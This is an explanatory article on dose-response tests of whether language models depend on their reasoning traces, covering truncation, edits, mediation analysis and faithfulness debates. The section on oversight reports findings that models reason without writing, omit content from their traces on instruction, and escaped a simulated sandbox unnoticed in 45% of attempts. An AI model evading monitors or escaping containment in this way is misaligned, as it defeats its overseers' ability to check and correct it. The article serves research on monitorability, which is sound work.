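# Dose-response tests of whether a language model uses its intermediate computation

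## What it means for an answer to depend on intermediate computation

A dose-response test measures whether, and how strongly, a language model's answer depends on the intermediate computation between the question and the answer. The experimenter removes or damages that computation in increasing amounts and records what happens to the answer at each level.

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before replying, current models often write out their working, call other programs and read documents. Sometimes the answer depends on these steps, but they can also come before the answer without affecting it. The finished transcript looks the same in both cases, so a reader who naturally assumes that the answer is based on the steps may be wrong.

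The most familiar intermediate material is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes between the question and its final answer, also called a chain of thought or scratchpad. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a word problem about an invented people, the Huhulians. In the problem, 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its trace, the model calculates 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, or 7.2%, and it then picks 7.2% from five options.

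Tool results are the output of programs that the model calls. To multiply 4,817 by 263, a model may send the numbers to a calculator, which returns 1,266,871, and then include that figure in its reply. Retrieved text comes from a search. For example, a system may fetch an encyclopaedia passage that gives the opening date of the Eiffel Tower, 1889, and add it to the prompt with the question. Activations are the numbers that the network computes inside its layers to produce each token, and they do not appear as text. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model may form an internal representation of Texas before it produces the word "Austin".

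In each case the answer could have come from elsewhere. The model may be able to multiply without the calculator, or it may have learned the date 1889 in training. An answer relies on intermediate material if changing that material would change the answer or make it less likely.

### Three explanations for a correct trace

In the TV problem, the model gives correct working followed by the correct answer. At least three processes could have produced this output. The model may have used the content of the trace, taking 7.2% from the working and matching it to an option. It may have arrived at 7.2% before writing anything, in which case the trace did not affect the answer. Lanham and colleagues call this post-hoc reasoning. Or it may have benefited from the trace's length or format regardless of its content, since every extra token gives the network another round of computation and a careful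 style may elicit a more careful answer.

A correct trace beside a correct answer fits all three. A model that already has the answer can also write working that leads to it, and a model that gains only from the extra computation can fill the space with sound arithmetic. Collecting more correct traces does not help, because each of them has the same ambiguity. The explanations do make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter interferes, at least in their pure forms:

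| Process | Change a number in the trace | Delete the trace | Substitute filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the content | Answer follows the new number | Answer suffers | Answer suffers |
| The model settled the answer beforehand | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| The model benefits from length or format | Same answer | Answer suffers | Same answer if length alone helps |

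Lanham and colleagues had a second model rewrite one sentence of the trace for the TV problem so that 20% of TV owners, instead of 24%, had four or more sets. The first model then wrote the rest of the trace from that point. It calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not on the list, and chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, although the correct 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. A model that had settled on 7.2% and ignored its trace would have kept that answer. The edited trace still had the form of an ordinary worked solution, so the changed answer shows that the trace's content mattered on this question. This is a single sample, and when the same researchers cut traces short, they found that reliance on the trace varied widely from task to task.

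They also tried the substitution in the table's last column, replacing traces with strings of dots of various lengths. The dots did not raise accuracy above the no-trace level on any of eight multiple-choice tasks. This is evidence against extra computation as the source of the benefit in the model they used, an assistant with 175 billion parameters, but it may not hold for later models.

A model might also encode useful information in its punctuation or choice of words, where a human reader would miss it. The answer would then depend on the text but not on its apparent meaning. Performance stayed about the same when Lanham and colleagues had traces paraphrased, which suggests that it did not depend on the particular phrasing.

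A model can also rely on its trace without benefiting from it. On HellaSwag, a task in which the model picks the best continuation of a text, accuracy was 71% without a trace and 66% with one. The traces must have changed some answers, more from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Reliance and faithfulness

Evaluators often also want to know whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it accurately reports the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is different from reliance, which concerns the trace's effect on the answer, and either can occur without the other.

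Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that a trace can influence an answer while leaving out a reason for it. They put a hint before a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", always naming an option that the model had not originally chosen. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. Across three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, three datasets and three styles of hint, at least 80% of these switches came with a trace that never mentioned the hint. Yet replacing the traces with three dots changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In a separate causal analysis, they found that part of the hint's influence reached the answer through the trace.

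Zaman and Srivastava call these traces incomplete rather than unfaithful, arguing that any short text must leave out much of what a network computes. Their repeated sampling gave this view some support. One model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in sixteen attempts, but extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful trace must meet four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. A trace that omits a decisive hint fails on completeness even if the answer relies on every sentence in it.

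Conversely, a trace can accurately describe how a model reached its answer even when the answer does not depend on the trace. Suppose a model is asked which language most people speak in Paris, and the network links Paris to France and France to French before it writes a word. A trace that states those two links describes the process correctly, but the model still answers "French" if the trace is deleted.

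*the case for cot unfaithfulness is overstated*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, draws on cases like this. Researchers had been testing whether the question influences the answer only through the trace, and had treated departures from that pattern as unfaithfulness. nostalgebraist argues that the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in the ordinary sense. A trace can be faithful without it, because one earlier computation can produce both the trace and the answer, and the trace can accurately transcribe that computation. The pattern can also hold when the trace is unfaithful, because the answer may depend on the trace in an unexpected way. For example, the trace might give B as the reason for answer A while its wording carries a hidden argument from C, and the model would then answer A because of C.

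The post also questions what researchers learn when they corrupt the trace of an easy question. In its example, a machine takes over a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then switches off, and the person has to complete a sentence about the language of Paris. They can answer "Italian", which is consistent with what they just said, or "French", which is true. A model that answers "French" in this position is not relying on the false sentence, and a test that records this is correct. But the experimenter wrote the sentence, so the result is poor evidence that the traces the model writes for itself misreport its reasoning.

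*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defends the path that nostalgebraist rejects. It requires that the trace determine the answer, that it capture everything in the prompt relevant to the answer, and that changing it change the answer. Without the last requirement, a trace could always agree with the answer even though the model worked directly from the prompt. Much of this disagreement depends on what one wants from a trace. The Paris trace is good enough for someone who wants a correct description of how the model got to "French". Someone who reads traces to catch a misbehaving system has reason to ask for more, because if the model can do without the trace, the task doesn't force the trace to stay accurate. Intervening on the trace directly measures the model's reliance on it, but the result is evidence about faithfulness only under further assumptions.

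A model can rely on its trace in more than one way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its trace, which an experimenter can test by removing steps, from whether a wrong trace constrains what the model writes next, which requires inserting errors. A model may need written working for a long multiplication and still correct an error planted in it. A reader cannot determine reliance by checking which steps logically support the conclusion. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates logical support, which a reader infers from the meaning of the text, from dependence, which shows in the model's behaviour. In the TV problem, the 24% clearly supports the 7.2%, but it took an edit to show that the model was using it.

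### Why evaluators measure reliance

The practical interest comes largely from oversight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that it is now typical to have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. A monitor that reads this text has a chance to intervene if dangerous actions require written planning, but it may have nothing to find if the model can plan without writing. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

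One of those properties is the need to reason in writing. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, measured by the time a student would need.

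The result means there are more problems on which a trace might not affect the answer. It does not show that GPT-6 Astra ignores the traces it writes, because a model that can solve a problem without a trace may still use the trace when one is available. Testing this requires altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. This threatens faithfulness more than reliance, because the answer may still depend on a trace that deliberately omits something. Monitoring actions alone is a poor fallback. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, a monitor saw only the model's actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering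 an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version with safeguards off.

The shift towards unwritten reasoning seems to result from models' general improvement. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing out their steps. They call this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

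How much a model relies on its reasoning may depend on what it already knows as well as on its size. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model relies more on its reasoning when its weights hold less knowledge of the relevant fact, or when it has more trouble retrieving that knowledge. It predicts a stronger effect on recall questions than on problems the model has to work out, which require reasoning in any language. If this is right, no single figure can describe how much a model relies on its traces, because the same model could depend on them for an obscure fact but not for a well-known one. Evaluators would therefore have to measure reliance on the tasks they care about.

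### Dose, response and the dose-response curve

The terms "dose" and "response" come from pharmacology and toxicology, where researchers give different amounts of a substance and measure the effect of each. In tests of language models, the dose is how much an experimenter alters the intermediate material. For the TV problem, it could be the number of sentences deleted from the four-sentence trace, or the gap between the true 24% and a false figure. For a retrieved document, it could be the share of relevant sentences withheld, and for activations, the strength of the noise.

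The response is the outcome the experimenter measures at a given dose. Common choices are accuracy, the probability the model assigns to its original answer, and how often the answer changes. A dose-response curve plots the average response against the dose. Lanham and colleagues drew an early one for reasoning traces. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of the trace that the model received, and the vertical axis shows how often its answer matched the one it gave after the complete trace.

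## What varying the dose adds to an on/off test

Traces vary in length even when no experimenter interferes, but plotting accuracy against this natural dose can mislead because question difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it influences both length and accuracy and can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. Harder questions tend to draw longer traces and more wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 2,000 tokens on hard ones and gets 50% right. A plot would suggest that writing less improves accuracy, even though deleting the traces might cut accuracy on the hard questions to 10%.

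One remedy is to compare traces for the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, had ten models write 16 traces for each of 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 science questions. They subtracted the question's average from each trace's length and correctness, then correlated the results. For most models, shorter traces were still more often correct. Difficulty cannot explain this, since it is the same for every trace of a question, but other explanations remain. For example, a model that starts with a wrong approach may write more as it tries others, in which case the wrong approach causes both the length and the failure. The researchers' other results fit this account. The share of a trace's steps that belonged to abandoned approaches predicted errors more consistently than length did, and removing those steps from incorrect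 traces substantially raised accuracy.

Shorter reasoning traces can accompany higher accuracy even when the model uses the traces. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shorter traces are associated with higher accuracy, although revealing more of a given trace raises accuracy. *How AI agents search* describes a similar association for models that use search tools, but it is weak and does not hold for every agent.

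Difficulty can also make a trace look more informative than it is. Researchers have trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict, early in a trace, whether the final answer will be correct. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 as chance. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) reports published scores of 0.79 to 0.95. A measure of problem difficulty that used nothing from the trace scored 0.873 on 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 family models. Bulut also rebuilt one published classifier, which scored 0.849 from the first four tokens when ranking attempts at different problems, but 0.496 when ranking attempts at the same problem.

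The arithmetic behind this is simple. If λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem, then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

With one attempt per problem, λ is zero, so the pooled score depends entirely on comparisons between problems, and differences in their difficulty alone could explain it.

### The dispute over trace length and human response times

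The best-known argument about trace length compares models with people. De Varda and colleagues at MIT (2025) gave the same problems to volunteers and to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long trace before answering. They timed the people and counted the model's tokens. The seven tasks included arithmetic, logic and the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles that involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most for both people and models.

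Within tasks, the correlation between tokens and response times averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89. The correlation across task averages was 0.97, but that compares only seven points. The researchers concluded that thinking takes similar effort in reasoning models and humans. However, De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably takes place in a non-linguistic form.

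Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected to a causal reading of these figures. They argued that if the correlations reflected human-like reasoning, a longer trace should improve the model's performance and a shorter one should impair it. They tested this on six of the seven tasks with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high effort settings, and added a condition with no trace. Accuracy barely changed in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens for single-digit sums as for double-digit ones, which take people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models trained on long solutions to hard problems may simply reproduce that pattern.

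De Varda's group replied that traces are linked to accuracy and capture important dimensions of a problem's complexity. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested part of this with two gpt-oss models on six tasks. The models wrote more tokens for the harder kind of arithmetic problem in 47 of 48 comparisons, though some differences were not statistically reliable. This counts against the claim that token counts don't reflect complexity. The study's main result is that the correlation between token counts and human times across tasks stayed at about 0.89 at every effort setting. But the settings hardly changed the length of the traces, and on arithmetic they made practically no difference. By Hu and Wang's own standard, a correlation that persists when the manipulation fails is uninformative. Their statistical tests of whether effort changed the correlations within tasks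 were also inconclusive.

The no-trace condition in Vankov and colleagues' experiment avoids that weakness, because removing a trace certainly changes the dose. Its results suggest that gpt-oss-120b could do most of these tasks without its trace. The prediction that longer traces help is harder to test on arithmetic, because reasoning models already get nearly everything right and have little room to improve.

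The two findings are compatible. A model can write more on problems that people find hard without needing what it writes, because difficulty can increase both human response times and token counts. Question length could also affect both. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.669 between question length and human response time, so it adjusts for length before comparing people with models.

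Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data behind the dispute and found a case in which confounding hid a relationship. On the ARC puzzles, people's successful and failed attempts took nearly the same time on average, but among attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones took about 27% longer. The overall average hid this difference because puzzles that more people solved also took less time. When Wang pooled the models and held the puzzle fixed, their failed attempts had longer traces than their successful ones. The human comparison within puzzles is still limited because the attempts came from different people. Those who kept working may have been more motivated or more skilled, and either could explain both the extra time and the success.

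### Hill's biological gradient and its critics

Epidemiologists cannot assign people to decades of smoking, so they have long had to reason from observational data. In 1965 the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. One was the "biological gradient", or dose-response relationship, in which greater exposure goes with a greater effect. Hill's example was the death rate from lung cancer, which rises with the number of cigarettes smoked each day. He thought this added a great deal to the fact that smokers die of the disease more often than non-smokers. A rival explanation would also have to account for the difference between light and heavy smokers.

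Hill also warned that none of his nine viewpoints can give indisputable evidence for or against a causal hypothesis, and that none is essential. Later critics expanded on both points as they apply to the dose-response gradient.

A confounder with close enough ties to both exposure and disease can create a dose-response relationship even when the exposure doesn't cause the disease, as the epidemiologist Noel Weiss pointed out in *Inferring Causal Relationships* (1981). For example, the risk of Down's syndrome rises with birth order because mothers of later children tend to be older, and the trend largely disappears among mothers of the same age. De Varda's correlation of 0.97 is ambiguous evidence about what the trace does, because a confounder could produce it too.

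A real cause need not produce a steady gradient. Some causes have no effect below a threshold, and others reverse at high doses. Too little vitamin A damages health, for example, and so does too much. Trace length may behave in the same way. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on questions that a model could sometimes solve was highest when the trace was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and it fell when traces were longer or shorter than that. On easy questions and on the hardest ones, accuracy varied little with length. A test for a straight-line trend could miss the peak, and so could an average over all three kinds of question. However, these lengths varied naturally, so the pattern does not prove that length caused the differences in accuracy.

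The statistician Paul Rosenbaum turned the argument into a calculation in *Does a dose-response relationship reduce sensitivity to hidden bias?* (2003). His method measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to influence who receives which dose to explain away the result. A dose-response gradient sometimes makes a study less sensitive to this hidden bias, but not always, and a study without a gradient can be less sensitive than a study with one. Researchers therefore have to do the calculation on their own data.

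### When the experimenter assigns the dose

Testing every question at every dose removes the link between difficulty and dose. A hard question then counts equally towards the 25% and 75% points, so difficulty cannot create a slope between them.

When experimenters assign the doses, two are enough to show that some effect exists. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems was 6% from the question alone and 97% with the reasoning chain, so supplying the chain made a difference. Hill treated the gradient as evidence of a cause. In an experiment with assigned doses, the on/off contrast provides that evidence, and the intermediate doses help to locate the effect, measure its size and separate rival explanations.

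For example, the dose in Bulut's experiment with token budgets is how much a model may write, from nothing upward. The experiment excludes problems that the model solved almost immediately. The table gives the percentage of the remaining problems that each of two small models solved.

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 0% | 19% | 45% | 79% |
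| Gemma-4 | 10–12% | 10–12% | 10–12% | 10–12% |

At the smallest budget both models do badly, and Gemma-4 is slightly ahead. Ministral-3 improves at larger budgets, which shows that it had lacked room to work. Gemma-4's average stays flat up to 8,192 tokens, so a shortage of tokens within that range does not explain its failures. Results at the two middle budgets show that Ministral-3 gained with every doubling, so no single threshold accounts for its improvement. Although Gemma-4's average was flat, its success rate fell at least once as the budget grew on 18 of 40 problems. Each rate comes from only four attempts, so chance probably explains many of these falls, but five problems had drops of at least half.

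A model may not receive the dose it is assigned. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) counts the tokens that models actually used, because a reasoning budget controls that number less directly than it appears to. Hu and Wang's effort settings had the same weakness. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a shorter trace may only mean the model stopped sooner, not that it reasoned more concisely. They therefore compared paired runs of the same question at matched token limits. Experimenters who instead truncate a finished trace know exactly how much text the model received.

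### Four models with the same on/off result

An invented example shows how much a test with only two doses can miss. Four models answer the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five options. For each question, the experimenter gives the model the first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its trace and asks for an immediate answer. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Shape of the curve | No trace | 25% | 50% | 75% | Full trace |
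|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Late jump | 40% | 40% | 41% | 43% | 80% |
| Early plateau | 40% | 79% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Dip | 40% | 31% | 26% | 45% | 80% |

In an on/off test, the trace adds 40 percentage points for all four models. At least 400 answers must therefore have changed, so none of the models had settled all its answers beforehand. But the models differ if a developer halves the traces to save money. The model with the steady rise loses 20 points, the one with the late jump loses 39, and the one with the early plateau loses none. The model with the dip loses 54 and scores lower than it would with no trace.

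We would expect this steady rise if useful content ran through the whole trace, with each quarter worth about ten points. Extra computation could produce the same line, and a test with filler of equal length would help separate the two explanations. The line could also be an average of abrupt changes. Suppose 400 questions each flip from wrong to right at one decisive sentence, and 100 of those sentences fall in each quarter of the trace. The average then rises by exactly ten points per quarter, although the model doesn't improve gradually on any single question. The experimenter would have to plot each question separately to see whether the changes are abrupt.

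With the late jump, the first three quarters of the tokens add only three points, so a benefit from length alone is unlikely. The result normally appears in the last quarter of a trace, and the model may be copying it. Truncation can't show whether the earlier steps matter, because the model never sees the ending without them. Giving the model only the last quarter would test that. The jump might also occur because so little work remains by then that the model can finish it without writing.

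Bulut found a comparable effect in Ministral-3. When Bulut gave the model part of its own trace and 1,024 tokens to continue, it seemed to make breakthroughs partway through the trace. With 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace. The apparent breakthroughs were the points where the rest of the solution became short enough to fit within 1,024 tokens. Of the 178 pairings of both models with 89 problems, only one met Bulut's test for a partial trace that provided a benefit a fresh start could not.

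Accuracy plateaus early, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first quarter of the trace. That quarter may establish the right method, leaving steps that the model can complete internally, or it may only put the model into a more careful style. It may even contain the answer, with the rest of the trace serving as a check. Smaller doses, such as 5%, 10% and 15%, would show where the rise begins. The model can reach the same accuracy without the last three quarters, though it may still use them when they are present.

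The dip shows that not every part of the trace helps. The traces may often start by exploring a tempting wrong option and reject it later, so that a model cut off halfway adopts it. Or unfinished text may disrupt the model whatever it contains. Misleading content is the more likely cause if the wrong answers match the option under discussion at the cut, and disruption is more likely if they are scattered across the options. A tester who compared no trace only with half a trace would conclude that reasoning harms this model, while one who compared no trace only with the full trace would conclude that it doubles the model's accuracy.

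## Which effect is being measured

Each accuracy in the four-model example is an average over many questions at one dose. Statisticians define such averages in terms of potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y(d) is the response that one unit would have at dose d. Here, a unit is a single question put to a model. If d is the number of steps removed from a trace, Y(0) is 1 if the model answers correctly with its whole trace and 0 if it doesn't. Y(3) is the same score with three steps removed.

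Hirano and Imbens (2004), in *The Propensity Score with Continuous Treatments*, call the set of potential outcomes for one unit its unit-level dose-response function. Averaging these functions over units gives the dose-response curve, m(d) = E[Y(d)], and the effect of dose d is m(d) − m(0). If a model answers 90% of questions correctly with intact traces and 75% with three steps removed, the effect of the removal is −15 percentage points. The effect can be zero even when the traces matter, if the removal makes as many wrong answers right as it makes right answers wrong.

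In medicine, nobody can observe the whole unit-level function Y(d), because a patient who takes one dose cannot also take another in the same circumstances. A language model starts every run from the same weights and has no record of earlier runs unless someone supplies it, so an experimenter can test the same question at every dose. If the model samples its words at random, Y(d) varies between runs and the experimenter has to average over several of them.

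Assigning the doses also ensures what Hirano and Imbens call weak unconfoundedness, which means that among units with the same known characteristics, the outcome a unit would have at a given dose is unrelated to the dose it received. A study can lose this property even after a fair assignment, as happened in their own study of how Massachusetts lottery prizes affected winners' later earnings. Chance determined the prizes, but about half the winners did not respond to the survey, and those with larger prizes were less likely to respond. Among the 237 winners in the sample, those with larger prizes tended to be older, male and better paid before the win. An evaluator can create the same problem by discarding unreadable answers. If damaged traces produce more of them, the questions that remain at high doses are no longer a fair sample.

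### Direct and indirect effects

The causal graph for a reasoning trace connects the question, the trace and the answer. One arrow runs from the question to the trace, and another from the trace to the answer. A third runs directly from the question to the answer, because the model can still read the question when it answers. The trace is a mediator, a variable through which the question affects the answer, but it need not carry the whole effect.

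Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) defines the effects along these arrows. To apply the definitions here, let Y(q, t) be the response to question q with trace t, and let T(q) be the trace the model writes for q. Suppose q is the TV problem with its original 24%, and q′ is a version with 20%, for which the correct answer is 6%. Y(q, t) is 1 if the model answers 6% and 0 otherwise.

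| Effect of changing q to q′ | Definition | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(q′, T(q′))] − E[Y(q, T(q))] | Changes the question and lets the model write a new trace |
| Controlled direct | E[Y(q′, t)] − E[Y(q, t)] | Changes the question and supplies the same chosen trace t both times |
| Natural direct | E[Y(q′, T(q))] − E[Y(q, T(q))] | Changes the question but keeps the trace written for q |
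| Natural indirect | E[Y(q, T(q′))] − E[Y(q, T(q))] | Keeps the question but supplies the trace written for q′ |

Pearl illustrates the difference between the two direct effects with a drug that works only alongside aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. It does have a controlled direct effect if the doctor fixes the aspirin dose above zero. A direct effect therefore depends on the level at which the experimenter fixes the mediator.

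Natural effects are hard to study in humans because they require knowing how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. *Causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventions* (Díaz and Hejazi, 2019) points out that even a randomised trial cannot identify them, so experiments cannot refute claims about them. With a language model, the experimenter can run q′, save the trace and paste it under q. The model's weights and the text of the question and trace determine the probability of every answer, so no hidden common cause of trace and answer can distort the comparison.

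The direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Suppose a model answers 6% if, and only if, the question and the trace both contain the 20% figure. The total effect is 1, but the natural direct and indirect effects are both 0, because changing the question or the trace alone doesn't change the answer. Pearl showed that the two effects add up to the total in linear systems. In general, the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which in this example is 0 − (−1) = 1. A statement such as "70% of the effect goes through the trace" may therefore have no clear meaning for a language model.

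An evaluator who edits a trace keeps the question fixed and replaces T(q) with an edited trace t*. The difference, E[Y(q, t*)] − E[Y(q, T(q))], is the effect of the trace on the answer, whereas the effects in the table all start from a change of question. The edit estimates a natural indirect effect only if t* is what the model would have written for some other question. Changing 24% to 20% throughout the TV trace comes close to meeting this condition, but inserting a sentence that no question would elicit does not.

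### Whether a score follows an edited checklist

An edit is easiest to interpret when it implies exactly one new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with this property. In one of them, RiceChem, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist of true-or-false rubric items, then gives a grade equal to the number of true items. The researchers changed the completed checklist, left the question and the student's answer alone, and had the model supply only the grade. For an answer about the ionisation energies of silicon, one model marked seven of eight items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers switched one of the seven to false, the model gave a 6.

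The other tasks had the same structure. In AVeriTeC, the model derives a verdict on a claim from yes-or-no sub-questions, and in TabFact it derives one from a formal query on a table. In CRUXEval, the model records the variables at each line of a short Python program and then gives the output. The researchers tested twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the one its intermediate structure implied, averaged across the models.

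| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| TabFact | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns, which is about 18 points for RiceChem and 7 for TabFact. The gap on TabFact is small mostly because answers rarely matched the query before the edit. Among cases that matched before the edit, about 72% still matched after it on RiceChem, 65% on AVeriTeC, 75% on TabFact and 49% on CRUXEval. On this measure, TabFact is in line with RiceChem and AVeriTeC, and CRUXEval is clearly the worst.

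The direct arrow from question to answer could explain many of the failures. On CRUXEval, a model can ignore the edited record and work out the output from the program. The answers of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched its own record in 74% of cases, but matched the record both before and after the edit in only 16%. A model may also try to use the edited structure but get the final calculation wrong. To test this, the researchers had models pass the structure to a tool that did the calculation. The gap then fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and task, and the researchers concluded that much of the apparent failure to follow edits came from difficulty with the calculation.

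That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. The tool takes over the calculation, but it also removes the direct route around the edited structure. A model can now bypass the structure only by altering it while copying it into the tool call. Either change could shrink the gap. The researchers favour the second explanation for CRUXEval, where larger Qwen models had been worse at following edits and improved most with the tool.

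They also found that models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. They took this as evidence that edits disrupt answers more easily than they repair them. However, they made corrections only where the model had filled in the structure wrongly, and introduced errors only where it had filled it in correctly. The two kinds of edit were therefore tested on different questions, and those used for corrections were probably harder, so the difference may not come from whether the edit corrected or introduced an error.

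Telling models to give the structure priority had mixed results. With the strongest wording, the share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B's answer matched the structure both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the same model to prefer answers that followed edits raised this share to 73% on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, that training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but left the share almost unchanged at 29%, so a model can become much better at a task without relying more on the structure it writes.

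### What to do with the later steps

No further steps come between a completed checklist and the grade. In an ordinary trace, however, later steps build on earlier ones, so an experimenter who edits step 4 of 10 must decide what to do with steps 5 to 10, and that decision can affect the result more than the edit does.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it uses its own ten-step traces. The experimenter replaces a correct number in step 4 with a wrong one and tries three ways of handling the remaining steps.

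| Steps 5 to 10 | Accuracy | Question the experimenter can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fixed | 85% | Does the answer depend on step 4 when everything written after it is still there? |
| Regenerate | 88% | If step 4 had gone wrong, how often would the model still have reached the right answer? |
| Delete | 50% | How often can the model answer immediately from the first four steps when one of them is wrong? |

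When the later steps stay fixed, they still contain results calculated from the correct number, and the model can usually read the answer from them. Some answers change because the trace now contradicts itself. With regeneration, the model writes steps 5 to 10 afresh. It sometimes carries the wrong number forward, but more often it corrects the mistake or recalculates from the question. Deleting the later steps removes both the old results and the space to work out new ones.

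Pearl's definitions also apply inside the trace, with step 4 as the cause and the later steps as the mediator. Holding the later steps fixed estimates the natural direct effect of the edit, which is −5 points, while regenerating them estimates the total effect, which is −2 points. The total effect is smaller in magnitude because the model can adapt its later steps to the error, which recovers three of the five points.

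The 40-point drop after deletion combines the effect of the wrong number with the effect of losing six steps. To separate the two, the experimenter needs to truncate the trace after the correct version of step 4. If that gives 56%, the missing steps account for 34 points and the wrong number for 6. This 6-point difference is the controlled direct effect of the wrong number when the later steps are deleted.

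These figures don't show whether the model used step 4 when it first wrote the trace. The model may have calculated all of steps 5 to 10 from it, and holding those steps fixed preserves its contribution. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers removed or altered one step and left the rest of the trace intact. This had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. A likely reason is that the later steps preserved the contribution of the changed step. The researchers attribute the result to redundancy, meaning that the model could recover the answer from other steps.

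*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses regeneration. It starts with traces that led Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, to correct answers, then corrupts one step, deletes everything after it and makes the model continue. The continuation ended in a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Since every original answer was correct, these percentages estimate the total effect of the corruption on those questions.

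The researchers prefer this method to showing the model the whole edited trace and asking for the answer in a separate turn, which would let it solve the problem again from the question. But a model can also solve it again while continuing a trace, because the question is still in its context. On the grade-school problems, they classified 94.5% of continuations as silently bypassing the error. This shows that the model could recover when it could keep writing, but it doesn't show that the model had no use for the original step.

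When the experimenter removes a step instead of corrupting it and lets the model regenerate the rest, the model may write the missing step again. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, guarded against this by requiring the new steps to differ in meaning from the removed step and the steps that depended on it. With this rule, the experiment tests whether another route leads to the answer, rather than whether the model can restore the original route.

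### Three assumptions about the edit

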